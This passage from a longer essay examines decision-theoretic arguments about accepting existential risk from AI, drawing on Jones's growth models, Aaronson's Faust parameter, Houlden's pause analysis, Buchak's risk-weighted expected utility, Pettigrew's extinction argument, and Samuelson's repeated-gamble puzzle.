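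Jones also concludes that poor people have more reason to take such gambles than rich people do. If γ is 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 times their own annual consumption to someone who consumes half the average, and they should want to run the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. For someone who consumes twice the average, a year of life is worth 13 times their annual consumption, and they should refuse even at a 1% yearly risk.

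### A single gamble on permanent growth

The second model is closer to the argument for a better-than-even gamble, because the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, there is a one-time risk, δ, that everyone dies at once. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year, or becomes infinite immediately in what economists call a singularity.

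Adopting AI is better when (1 − δ) times welfare with AI is larger than welfare without it. The existential risk cutoff, the highest chance of human extinction at which adoption still raises expected welfare, is therefore

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI).

The fraction in this formula is S/V, the break-even probability of success, so Jones's model is a way to estimate S/V instead of guessing it. The table gives each cutoff, with the implied chance of success in brackets.

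| If AI succeeds | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% (65%) | 4.9% (95.1%) | 1.9% (98.1%) |
| Infinite consumption | 93% (7%) | 7.1% (92.9%) | 2.6% (97.4%) |
| 10% growth, mortality halved | 57% (43%) | 29% (71%) | 26.5% (73.5%) |
| Infinite consumption, mortality halved | 95% (5%) | 30.4% (69.6%) | 26.9% (73.1%) |

None of these required chances is very close to 50%. In the top row, extinction would lose about 20 times as much as 10% growth would gain if γ is 2, and about 52 times as much if γ is 3. A 70% chance of success, the top of Noosphere89's original range for alignment by default, would justify the gamble with near-log utility. With γ at 2, it would justify the gamble only if AI brought both infinite consumption and much longer lives.

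Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little when γ is 2, because utility is already 6 and its ceiling is 7. If people had no prospect of growth without AI, that gain would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would also move people towards the ceiling, though more slowly. In Jones's model this halves the gain from AI, so the cutoff is 7.1%. With γ at 1.01, the ceiling is 106, which leaves far more room for improvement.

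If γ is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. In lecture slides from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, he gives rounder figures for the risk worth taking to get 10% growth, which are 33% with log utility and 2% or less with γ at 2 or 3. The second figure is lower than the 4.9% that his 2023 paper gives for a γ of 2. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk averse than most people, which would help explain why they are so keen to go ahead.

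*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) overstates Jones's result when it says that growth outweighs the risk only with near-log utility or large gains in life expectancy. If the one-off risk were 1%, adopting AI would raise expected welfare in every cell of the table. Someone who puts the risk at Noosphere89's lowest figure, 0.1%, can accept Jones's most cautious assumptions and still favour going ahead. Someone who puts it at 10%, the top of the same range, can favour going ahead for growth alone only if γ is close to 1.

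### Doubts about the ceiling and the timing

The low cutoffs depend on the ceiling, which may rise over time. Tom Houlden (2024) relays this doubt from the economist Philip Trammell in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. People keep inventing new products, so unlimited wealth can buy a better life today than it could a thousand years ago.

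Suppose that γ is 2 and successful AI raises the ceiling from 7 to 14, while the future without AI stays the same. The cutoff for infinite consumption then rises from 7% to 54%, so a slightly worse than even chance of success is enough. A person who expects AI to improve life in ways that more of today's goods could not has a reason to reject Jones's lower figures, though they would need to explain why the same improvements wouldn't eventually come without AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a related complaint, that models which value only consumption, total utility or survival leave out much of what would make life after advanced AI good.

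Timing, by contrast, lowers the risk worth taking. In the model, growth jumps to 10% as soon as people adopt AI, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the gains to come slowly. Production is like a chain with many links, and even if computers do some tasks very quickly, the tasks they can't do hold back the rest. Growth takes off only after AI has automated nearly all the weak links. The dangers may come sooner, because someone who uses AI to break one weak link, for example by hacking the financial system, can do a lot of damage. With γ at 2, if the risk comes immediately and the faster growth starts 20 years later, the cutoff in Jones's one-off model falls from 4.9% to about 2.3%.

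### The Faust parameter

People can also set a cutoff by asking themselves how much risk they would accept. In *Should GPT exist?*, published in February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the "Faust parameter". It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as they have answers. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

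Aaronson's 2% cutoff implies a required success rate of 98%, almost exactly what Jones's model gives for 10% growth with γ at 3. The agreement is a coincidence, since Aaronson weighs the risk against gaining knowledge rather than economic growth, and he didn't derive his number from anything. But his cutoff shows that someone can be thrilled by what AI might discover and still demand odds far better than even.

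One reader replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom from AI below about 30%, so anyone with a Faust parameter of 0.02 should oppose building it. Others mistook the 0.02 for a forecast. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that it was the risk he would accept, not the risk he estimated. His estimate happened to be the same, with a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". If AI might also prevent a catastrophe, the future without it is worth less, so the tolerable risk is higher.

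### Why longer life escapes diminishing returns

In the bottom half of Jones's table, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With 10% growth, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ is 3.

Extra consumption improves a year that a person would have lived anyway, and there is a limit to how good it can make that year. An extra year of life adds the whole value of that year. Each added year is worth more to people when they are richer, so the two kinds of benefit reinforce each other. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. If AI adds half a percentage point to a person's yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe and takes half a point off their chance of dying from disease, their chance of surviving the year is unchanged. This treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as no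 worse than the certain death of 1% of people, which many would dispute.

Nearly all of the jump comes from longevity. After accounting for births and deaths, the planner discounts the future at an effective rate of 2% a year without AI and 1.5% with it. A steady stream of benefits is worth a third more at 1.5% than at 2%, which justifies a 25% risk of losing everything, before counting any extra growth. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, the cutoff with γ at 2 would still be about 26%.

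Curing diseases is therefore a much stronger reason to take a big gamble on AI than getting rich. But this depends on AI being necessary for the cures. The model keeps mortality at 1% forever if people decline the gamble, so any progress that ordinary medicine would make counts as a benefit of AI. Nick Bostrom later built a model of AI timing around the life expectancy of people now alive.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff if mortality stays the same, but raises it if people live longer. When Jones lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the cutoff for infinite consumption with unchanged mortality falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. It falls because more of the future is at stake and later generations would have been rich anyway. As the effective discount rate approaches zero, so does this cutoff.

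If AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises to 91% for both values of γ. The effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. A steady stream of benefits is worth eleven times as much at the lower rate, so a one-in-eleven chance of getting it is about as good as declining the gamble.

Few people would accept a 90% chance of extinction in return for longer lives. The model produces this figure partly because it keeps the birth rate the same when deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. In another example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year, everyone lives for a fixed number of years, and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the population and total utility, so the cutoff is 50%. The stakes are symmetric in this case because success doubles the value of the future and failure removes it. This result depends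 on rather special assumptions, including that a world with twice as many people alive at any time is twice as good.

Houlden makes the role of population explicit by letting it grow while the AI is running. In Jones's first model, population growth subtracts from the extinction risk. If the yearly risk is 1% and AI makes the population grow by 0.5% a year, the planner should act as if the risk were 0.5%. With γ at 2 and 10% economic growth, the best length of time to run the AI then rises from 4.5 to 11 years, and the total risk from 4% to about 10%. If the population growth rate equals the yearly risk, the planner should never stop running the AI. Someone who doesn't think creating extra happy people makes up for killing existing ones will see this as a fault in the planner's objective.

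### Growth without AI and the option of pausing

In Jones's first model, growth stops when people switch the AI off. Houlden instead assumes that the economy then grows at an ordinary 2% a year, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth under AI, the best running time for near-log utility falls from 37 to 15 years. For γ of 2 or 3, the planner should no longer use the AI at all. If AI brings 30% growth instead, adding ordinary growth makes only a modest difference, because 2% is small compared with 30%.

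Houlden then considers a pause, which would delay the benefits but might let safety researchers make AI less dangerous. His first example is a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with 30% growth afterwards. The pause helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9%. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while in some other cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%.

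Longer pauses can lower the risk further. If the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting, it drops from 1% to 0.6% after five years and to 0.27% after thirteen. Houlden's original results suggested that pausing was worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions, which excluded higher values of γ. He added a correction on 14 August 2025 because his code had found only the best choice among nearby options and missed better ones further away. The corrected version finds worthwhile pauses where the original had found none.

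A gamble on AI can pass the break-even test and still be a mistake if a better version of it will be available later. Suppose that γ is 2, the discount rate is 2%, AI brings 30% growth and the risk falls at the same 10% a year. Starting immediately is then better than never using AI, but a ten-year pause gives a future about 0.9% better than starting immediately. A short wait can look worse than no wait, because it gives up some growth and barely reduces the risk. The case for pausing assumes that waiting makes AI safer, which Houlden says is unlikely without investment in safety.

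### Paying for better odds

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

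The model allows for the possibility that safety spending may not work very well. In the baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which takes effect after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

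Diminishing returns explain why the numbers are so large. A rich society loses little utility when it cuts its consumption by a few per cent, but it would lose a great deal if everyone died. The 1% risk in this example is below every cutoff in Jones's earlier table, so a planner would choose AI at that risk over no AI, but would also pay heavily to reduce the risk. Even if building AI is better than never building it, developers may therefore be spending too little on safety.

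Since the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with the extinction risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for how well the spending works. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

Optimal spending is zero in cases where the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, Jones's approximation implies that the first dollar of safety spending yields roughly three dollars of benefit. If the extinction risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would yield only 30 cents, and spending nothing would be best. Growiec and Prettner (2025), who compare scenarios from human extinction to an economy of abundance, also find that even unlikely catastrophes justify large investments in AI safety.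 In his October 2025 slides, Jones suggests that spending $100 billion, about 0.3% of US GDP, would be easy to justify.

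## Decision rules that give bad outcomes extra weight

Diminishing returns are one reason to turn down a gamble with equal amounts at stake. Another is a dislike of risk itself, which even people who value every extra unit equally can have. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets as much pleasure from her two-hundredth new species as from her first. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the chances are even. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, so it has the higher expected utility. Pettigrew thinks it would be quite rational for her to choose the first.

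In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak separates the two kinds of caution with an example. Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 than an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little else to buy. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. If we assume that both maximise expected utility, we have to conclude that each values the second $50 less than the first, which is false of Bob.

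That assumption also has strange consequences at higher stakes. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. If diminishing marginal utility is their only reason, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a trillion dollars. Hardly anyone would refuse that, so some of people's caution about small bets must have another cause.

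### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's alternative to expected utility starts from the worst outcome. A gamble is worth at least the utility of its bad outcome, and the chance of doing better adds something to that. Under expected utility, it adds the size of the improvement multiplied by its probability, p. Under Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, we multiply the improvement by r(p) instead:

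u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)].

The risk function, r, turns each probability into a weight. An impossible improvement has a weight of 0, a certain one has a weight of 1, and the weight rises with the probability in between. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a risk-averse person has r(p) = p², so a 50% chance counts as only 25%. An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth $25 to someone who values money linearly. Sheila needs far less risk aversion than this to choose the 49 species, since an exponent of 1.03 is enough.

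If there are more than two outcomes, we start with the value of the worst one and add the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose a gamble pays $1 half the time, $2 a quarter of the time and $4 a quarter of the time. It always pays at least $1, with a 50% chance of at least $1 more and a 25% chance of another $2 beyond that. The average payoff is $2, but with r(p) = p² the gamble is worth only 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2, or about $1.38.

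Someone with r(p) = p² is risk-averse in this sense but still believes that a fair coin lands heads half the time. The risk function describes how much security they would give up for a chance of something better, and Buchak thinks rational people can differ about this just as they differ in what they want. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that the formula is identical to one John Quiggin introduced in 1982 to describe how people choose. Buchak's more controversial claim is that it is rational to choose this way.

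In a symmetric gamble, accepting is better when r(p) is above one half. More generally, r(p) must be above L/(G + L), which is the earlier break-even formula with r(p) in place of p. For the genetic upgrade, with its 70% chance of +1,000 and 30% chance of −1,000, r(p) = p² gives

−1,000 + 0.49 × 2,000 = −20.

This person should refuse the upgrade, although its expected utility is +400, because its chance of success is 70% and they need 71%. The table compares the break-even probabilities for three risk functions.

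| Size of the loss | r(p) = p (expected utility) | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| Twice the gain | 67% | 76% | 82% |
| Ten times the gain | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| A hundred times the gain | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

With r(p) = p², the highest tolerable chance of failure is between 41% and 50% lower in every row than under expected utility. This caution adds to the effect of diminishing returns. With γ = 2, someone who gambles half their income needs a 75% chance of success under expected utility, and 87% with r(p) = p².

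These thresholds assume that declining is safe. In an earlier example, humanity without AI had a 20% chance of destroying itself. Surviving without AI was worth 100, and successful AI was worth 200. With r(p) = p², declining is worth 0.8² × 100 = 64 and accepting is worth p² × 200, so the break-even probability of success is 57%. The world without AI also has risks, so disliking risk is not in general a reason to prefer it.

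Under this rule, as under expected utility, the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Someone who would bet their loose change on a 75% chance of doubling it must accept the same odds for civilisation, provided the gain and loss in utility remain equal. Changing the rule therefore doesn't undermine Noosphere89's claim that AI is a larger version of the upgrade. *Rational risk‐aversion* criticises both rules on this point and defends a third theory, in which attitudes to risk can vary with the stakes. Anyone who thinks 75% is good enough for a small bet but not for the survival of humanity needs a theory of that kind, or a reason to think the larger stakes are unequal.

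### Loss aversion and maximin

Many people give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. If each loss counts λ (lambda) times as much as an equal gain, a symmetric gamble is acceptable when p is above λ/(1 + λ). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic 1992 estimate of λ is 2.25, which puts the break-even probability at about 69%. The genetic upgrade narrowly passes, with a score of 700 − 2.25 × 300 = +25.

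Later estimates are mostly lower. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955, which implies a threshold of 66%. Healthcare Economist's blog post *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists an estimate of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, which would lower the threshold to 57%.

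All these figures describe how people do choose, usually in experiments or in shops, so they are a doubtful guide to how anyone should choose about AI. One problem is that the required chance of success depends on what a person counts as a loss. Suppose extinction is worth 0, the future without AI 100 and success 200. Someone who measures from the future without AI stands to gain or lose 100, and needs a 69% chance of success if λ is 2.25. Someone who thinks humanity is due the better future counts declining as a loss of 100 and extinction as a loss of 200. λ then multiplies both losses, so the threshold falls to 50%, even though the futures and the odds are the same. Under Buchak's rule the threshold doesn't move, because the weights depend only on how the outcomes rank.

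Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, is the extreme case. Losing a symmetric gamble is worse than declining it, so someone who follows maximin must decline even with a 99.9% chance of winning. Buchak represents such a person with a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1. Under that function, improving the odds from 70% to 99.9% adds nothing to the gamble's value, which is hard to accept. Easwaran develops a variant that puts infinite weight on the worst outcome but still gives some credit for better odds.

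Maximin also supports opponents of AI less than it first appears to. If there is any chance that humanity will die out without AI, and extinction is the worst that AI could do, then advancing AI and forgoing it have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### When extinction ranks above survival

People who dislike risk may worry more about survival than extinction if survival could lead to something worse than extinction. In an earlier example, success with AI had a 70% chance of leading to a future worth +400 and a 30% chance of one worth −400, with extinction at 0. The average value of success is +160, but with r(p) = p² it is worth −400 + 0.49 × 800 = −8, so a person with this risk function would prefer painless extinction to success.

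Pettigrew argues in more detail against longtermism, the view that the most urgent priority is to make the future long and good. He accepts the longtermists' values and changes only the decision rule. His unit of value is one year of extraordinarily happy human life, and he considers four futures.

- In the long happy future, ten billion people at a time live such lives for a billion years, which makes 10¹⁹ units.
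- The middling future covers everything that is good but not great, such as a long mediocre history or a short happy one. It is worth 10¹¹ units.
- In the third future, humanity goes extinct within a century after living at a mediocre level, for a total of 10⁴ units.
- In the long miserable future, ten billion people at a time suffer for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so this future is worth −10¹⁹ units.

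The table gives his probability for each future if nobody intervenes, and how much that future contributes to the total under two rules, in trillions of units.

| Future | Probability | Expected utility | r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 1 in 100,000 | +100 | +0.32 |
| Middling | About 99% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Early extinction | 1 in 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Long and miserable | 1 in 10 million | −1 | −1.5 |
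| Total | | +99.1 | −1.1 |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, and it dominates the total under expected utility. With an exponent of 1.5, r turns the very small chance of the best outcome into a far smaller weight, which shrinks that outcome's contribution by a factor of more than 300. The chance of avoiding the worst outcome is just short of certainty, where the curve is steepest, so the worst outcome gets one and a half times the weight it has under expected utility. The total is negative, so under this rule certain extinction, worth 10⁴ units, is better than carrying on.

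Pettigrew then imagines two charities. A donation to the Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of early extinction by one in 100,000, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless end for humanity, raises it by the same amount. The other three futures become more or less likely in proportion. Under expected utility, the first donation gains about a billion units and the second loses about as much. With an exponent of 1.5, the first donation is a loss and the second gains about nine million units, because making the miserable future less likely counts for more than losing some chance of the other two.

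Someone with this exponent is only moderately cautious. They would accept the genetic upgrade, which scores +171, and they would trade an 80% chance of 100 new bird species for a guaranteed 72 species. The reversal happens at an exponent of about 1.41, well below the 2 in Buchak's example.

The conclusion holds whatever the starting probability of extinction, and Pettigrew also finds that it holds for larger and smaller donations, but other changes overturn it. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future two to three times as valuable, without making the miserable one any worse, the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice at an exponent of 1.5. It would also be the better choice if the chance of the miserable future were one in 25 million instead of one in ten million, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of 2.5.

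The charities might also spend money on improving the future, not only on changing its length. Suppose both double the chance of the long happy future and make the miserable one less likely. At an exponent of 1.5, even a slight reduction in the chance of misery makes the Happy Future Fund better. At 1.7, the chance of misery has to fall nearly fivefold for that to happen, and at 2 the Quiet End Foundation is still better after a ninefold fall.

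Pettigrew also argues that people who don't mind risk may have to choose this way on behalf of those who do. He takes no position on what we should conclude, and expects many readers to reject the longtermists' values or their ethics rather than endorse hastening extinction. A reader could equally reject the risk function, since it seems odd for a one-in-ten-million chance of misery to outweigh everything good that might happen. Either way, risk aversion doesn't reliably support slowing AI down. It supports caution if extinction is the worst that could happen, but can make extinction seem preferable if the worst is a long future of suffering.

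### What expected utility has in its favour

Anyone who defends Buchak's rule has to reject independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition that improving one part of a lottery never makes the whole worse. The best-known evidence that people violate independence comes from a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw with 100 tickets, option A pays $1 million on every ticket. Option B pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on the last. Most people choose A. If those 89 tickets instead pay nothing under either option, A pays $1 million on 11 tickets and B pays $5 million on ten. Most people then choose B.

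The 89 tickets pay the same under A and B in each version, so the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, implies that they shouldn't affect the choice. No set of utilities makes both popular choices maximise expected utility, but Buchak's rule allows both. With r(p) = p², and $5 million worth twice as much as $1 million, A is worth 1 and B 0.99 in the first version, while A is worth 0.012 and B 0.02 in the second. In the first version, the 89 tickets help make A a certainty, which a risk-averse person values.

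Joe Carlsmith isn't much troubled by these choices, because he finds independence attractive once any fear or regret is counted as part of the prizes. Pettigrew (2020) argues in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that it can't. Redescribing outcomes this way works well for Sheila if she would regret turning down 49 species and then seeing none, but it works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to regret the gamble.

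Another criticism is that Allais's first option isn't really certain. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue that money is itself a gamble over the things that might come of having it, and Buchak responds to them in *Replies to Commentators*. Any future without AI is also a gamble over the things that might come of it.

#### Exploiting a risk-averse chooser

A more practical objection is that people who violate the sure-thing principle can act against their own interests. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI will be an ordinary technology, worth +10, and a 20% chance that it will transform the world. If it does transform the world, there is a 75% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 25% chance of losing 1,000. A person with r(p) = p² must decide now whether to go ahead. They face a 15% chance of +1,000, an 80% chance of +10 and a 5% chance of −1,000. This scores about −66, so they refuse.

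If they then learn that AI is ordinary, they will want to go ahead for the +10. They will also want to go ahead if they learn that it is transformative, because a 75% chance of success scores +125. A bookmaker could let them refuse, then tell them which kind of AI it is and charge them 5 units to change their mind. They would pay in either case and end up 5 units worse off than if they had accepted at the start.

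Briggs (2015) sets out Buchak's reply in a review of her book *Risk and Rationality*. Only a naive chooser, who never thinks ahead, falls for this trick. A sophisticated chooser predicts what they will do later and takes it into account. But they face a different problem, because they would give up 5 units to avoid finding out what kind of AI it is. They know that the information would lead them to go ahead, which they now consider worse than losing 5 units. Buchak accepts this but argues that they aren't passing up a better option that is open to them. They would now prefer to find out and still refuse, but they know they wouldn't refuse.

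A resolute chooser makes a plan at the start and keeps to it, so no bookmaker can exploit them. But they must turn down AI even after learning that it is a gamble they would like to take. Buchak thinks a risk-averse person can be either sophisticated or resolute. Neither approach seems comfortable for decisions about AI. Much of the point of AI research is to find out what the technology will do, and a good decision rule shouldn't make people ignore what they learn or pay to avoid learning it.

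Some philosophers consider arguments of this kind decisive. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and calls them compelling. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* is more guarded about the details. Different versions of independence support expected utility to different degrees and require different assumptions to defend.

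In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, an earlier draft of his argument, Pettigrew also imagines Sheila taking two trips. On each she can see 49 species for certain or take an even chance of 100 or none, but the second risky reserve has the birds exactly when the first doesn't. If she plays safe both times, she sees 98 species, when two risky choices would have guaranteed 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, her risk aversion will lead her to take the two risky trips, since together they carry no risk. If she doesn't know, her mistake resembles that of an expected utility maximiser who makes one bet, learns something new, and then makes a second that guarantees a loss across the two.

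Briggs points out a different problem with Buchak's rule, that it doesn't let us value one gamble separately from everything else at stake. To judge AI, a risk-averse person would also need to consider the chances of pandemics, nuclear war and everything else that might make the future better or worse. Expected utility lets us ignore anything that is the same whether or not we build AI.

#### Accepting a likely loss

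Exploitation arguments concern consistency, and they don't explain why someone should take a gamble that will probably fail. Carlsmith tries to explain why someone should choose a 1% chance of saving a thousand lives over saving one for certain. One of his arguments breaks the gamble into coin flips. If we are always indifferent between saving some number of people and an even chance of saving twice as many, then after seven flips, saving one person for certain is as good as a 0.8% chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving a thousand is better than that, because it is more likely to succeed and would save more people.

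A risk-averse person can reject this argument at its first step. With r(p) = p², they would accept a coin flip only if winning saved more than four times as many people as they could save for certain. For a series of seven flips, they would require more than 16,000 times as many. Carlsmith's reasoning can therefore persuade someone to accept the whole series only if they are already comfortable with each flip.

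Another of his arguments starts with an urn of 100 numbered balls. If we draw ball 1, we save a thousand people, including Bob. It seems no better or worse to save Bob on ball 2 instead, since the two balls are equally likely. For the same reason, we can move the rescue of Sally, another of the thousand, to ball 3, and continue until every ball saves ten people. We are now guaranteed to save ten, which is obviously better than saving one. Buchak's chooser must say that the moves matter. For them, each move that spreads the rescues more evenly is an improvement, because it makes saving nobody less likely.

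That denial is harder to maintain in Carlsmith's third argument, where a thousand people are drowning and we can either save one at random or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1% chance of living if we save one, and a 1% chance if we gamble. All of them want us to gamble, however risk averse they are, because ten times the chance of living is better under any risk function. Yet a rescuer with r(p) = p² who counts lives saved should save one for certain, since the gamble is worth only 0.01² × 1,000 = 0.1 of a life.

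Pettigrew replies to the complaint that his approach can override everyone's wishes. He describes two people, Ann and Bob, who both prefer an option that gives lower total utility whatever happens. Anyone who wants the highest total, including an expected utility maximiser, would overrule them too. But that case depends on Ann and Bob having different attitudes to risk. The drowning people can all have the same attitude, and an expected utility maximiser would do what they want. The complaint seems to be the strongest objection to using a risk-averse rule for decisions about other people's lives. It supports gambling on AI only if the gamble improves each person's prospects.

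Someone who refuses the 70% upgrade, while agreeing that its gain and loss are equal in well-being, has to reject either independence or the assumption that well-being is the quantity to average. Calling the refusal irrational means denying that it can be rational to care about how the possible outcomes are spread, as Sheila appears to. Those who accept a risk-averse rule can avoid Pettigrew's conclusion about extinction only by disputing the values or probabilities he assigns, or by denying that a personal preference for safety should govern moral choices.

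## Repeated gambles and the chance of losing everything

People who turn down a favourable gamble will often accept it if they can repeat it many times. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson describes offering some colleagues at lunch a bet on one coin toss, in which they would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One refused because he would "feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but he offered to take a hundred such tosses. Optimists about technology often reason in a similar way. They accept that any one invention may go wrong but expect a long series of them to leave the world better off.

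### A hundred coin tosses

The colleague's counter-offer looks sensible. He would gain $50 per toss on average, or $5,000 over a hundred tosses. He would lose money overall only if he called 33 or fewer correctly, which has about a one in 2,300 chance of happening. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's opinion that "no sane person would reject it".

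Samuelson thought the colleague had contradicted himself. The proof is clearest if we start from the last toss, as Stefánsson does. Suppose the colleague has finished 99 tosses and can still decline the hundredth. He could be anywhere from $9,900 poorer to $19,800 richer. If he would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth in that range, he will refuse the hundredth however the others went. Knowing this, he can treat the 99th toss as the last one, so he will refuse that too. The same reasoning works back to the first toss. So if he maximises expected utility, he can't refuse a single toss at every level of wealth and also accept a hundred.

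The condition about wealth matters because, as Samuelson added in a footnote, a long sequence might well be worth accepting for someone who would take single tosses once they were richer. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, went further and found that accepting a long series of individually unattractive bets is consistent with expected utility theory and "quite usual". Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, summarises Ross's conditions as requiring that losses can reduce utility by only a limited amount, while gains can increase it without limit.

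The utility functions with γ above 1 in Jones's model fail both conditions. Whelan finds that extra tosses can make the offer harder to accept for people with such functions. When γ is 2, someone needs at least $401 to accept one toss and at least $580 to accept five, because five losses in a row would cost $500.

Whelan thinks refusing the single toss was the stranger of the colleague's two choices. If the colleague had $10,001, he would need a γ above 48 to refuse one toss and below about 8.5 to accept a hundred, so no single γ fits both choices. Whelan thinks loss aversion is the most likely explanation. The colleague may also have assumed that he could stop whenever he liked. Whelan cites the economist Christian Gollier's result that someone who can quit after early losses may accept a toss as part of a sequence even if they would refuse it alone. The freedom to stop is valuable in technology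 too, as long as people can still stop after a failure.

The colleague defended his choice by saying he was virtually sure to come out ahead. Samuelson considered the general rule behind this defence, which is to choose the option more likely to leave you better off. This is the better-than-even argument without the condition of equal stakes. Under this rule, people should accept a 51% chance of winning a million dollars with a 49% chance of losing a million. Samuelson thought that few people could accept such a bet, and that few of those who could would choose to.

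The rule can also produce circular rankings. Suppose gamble X has a 51% chance of gaining 1 and a 49% chance of losing 10, while gamble Z has a 51% chance of losing 1 and a 49% chance of gaining 10. The rule ranks X above doing nothing, and doing nothing above Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z turns out better than X about 74% of the time, so the rule also ranks Z above X.

Stefánsson finds a different weakness in Samuelson's proof. The proof assumes that if the colleague would refuse an extra toss after every possible result of the first 99, he must prefer 99 tosses to 100. This follows from event-wise dominance, the principle that you should prefer an option overall if you prefer it given each of several events, one of which must happen. A weaker principle, state-wise dominance, applies only when each event is specific enough to leave nothing uncertain. It doesn't support the proof,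 because in half of these fully specified cases the extra toss wins and the colleague would be glad to have it.

Event-wise dominance is nearly as strong as the sure-thing principle, so anyone who rejects that principle because of its treatment of risk, as Buchak does, can reject the proof. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², someone who values every dollar equally scores one toss at −$25, two at −$12.50 and three at about +$9, so they should refuse one or two tosses but accept three. Stefánsson credits the philosopher Johanna Thoma with the awkward consequence that the same person may have to refuse a bet when they consider it alone but accept it as one of all the bets they will face in their life.

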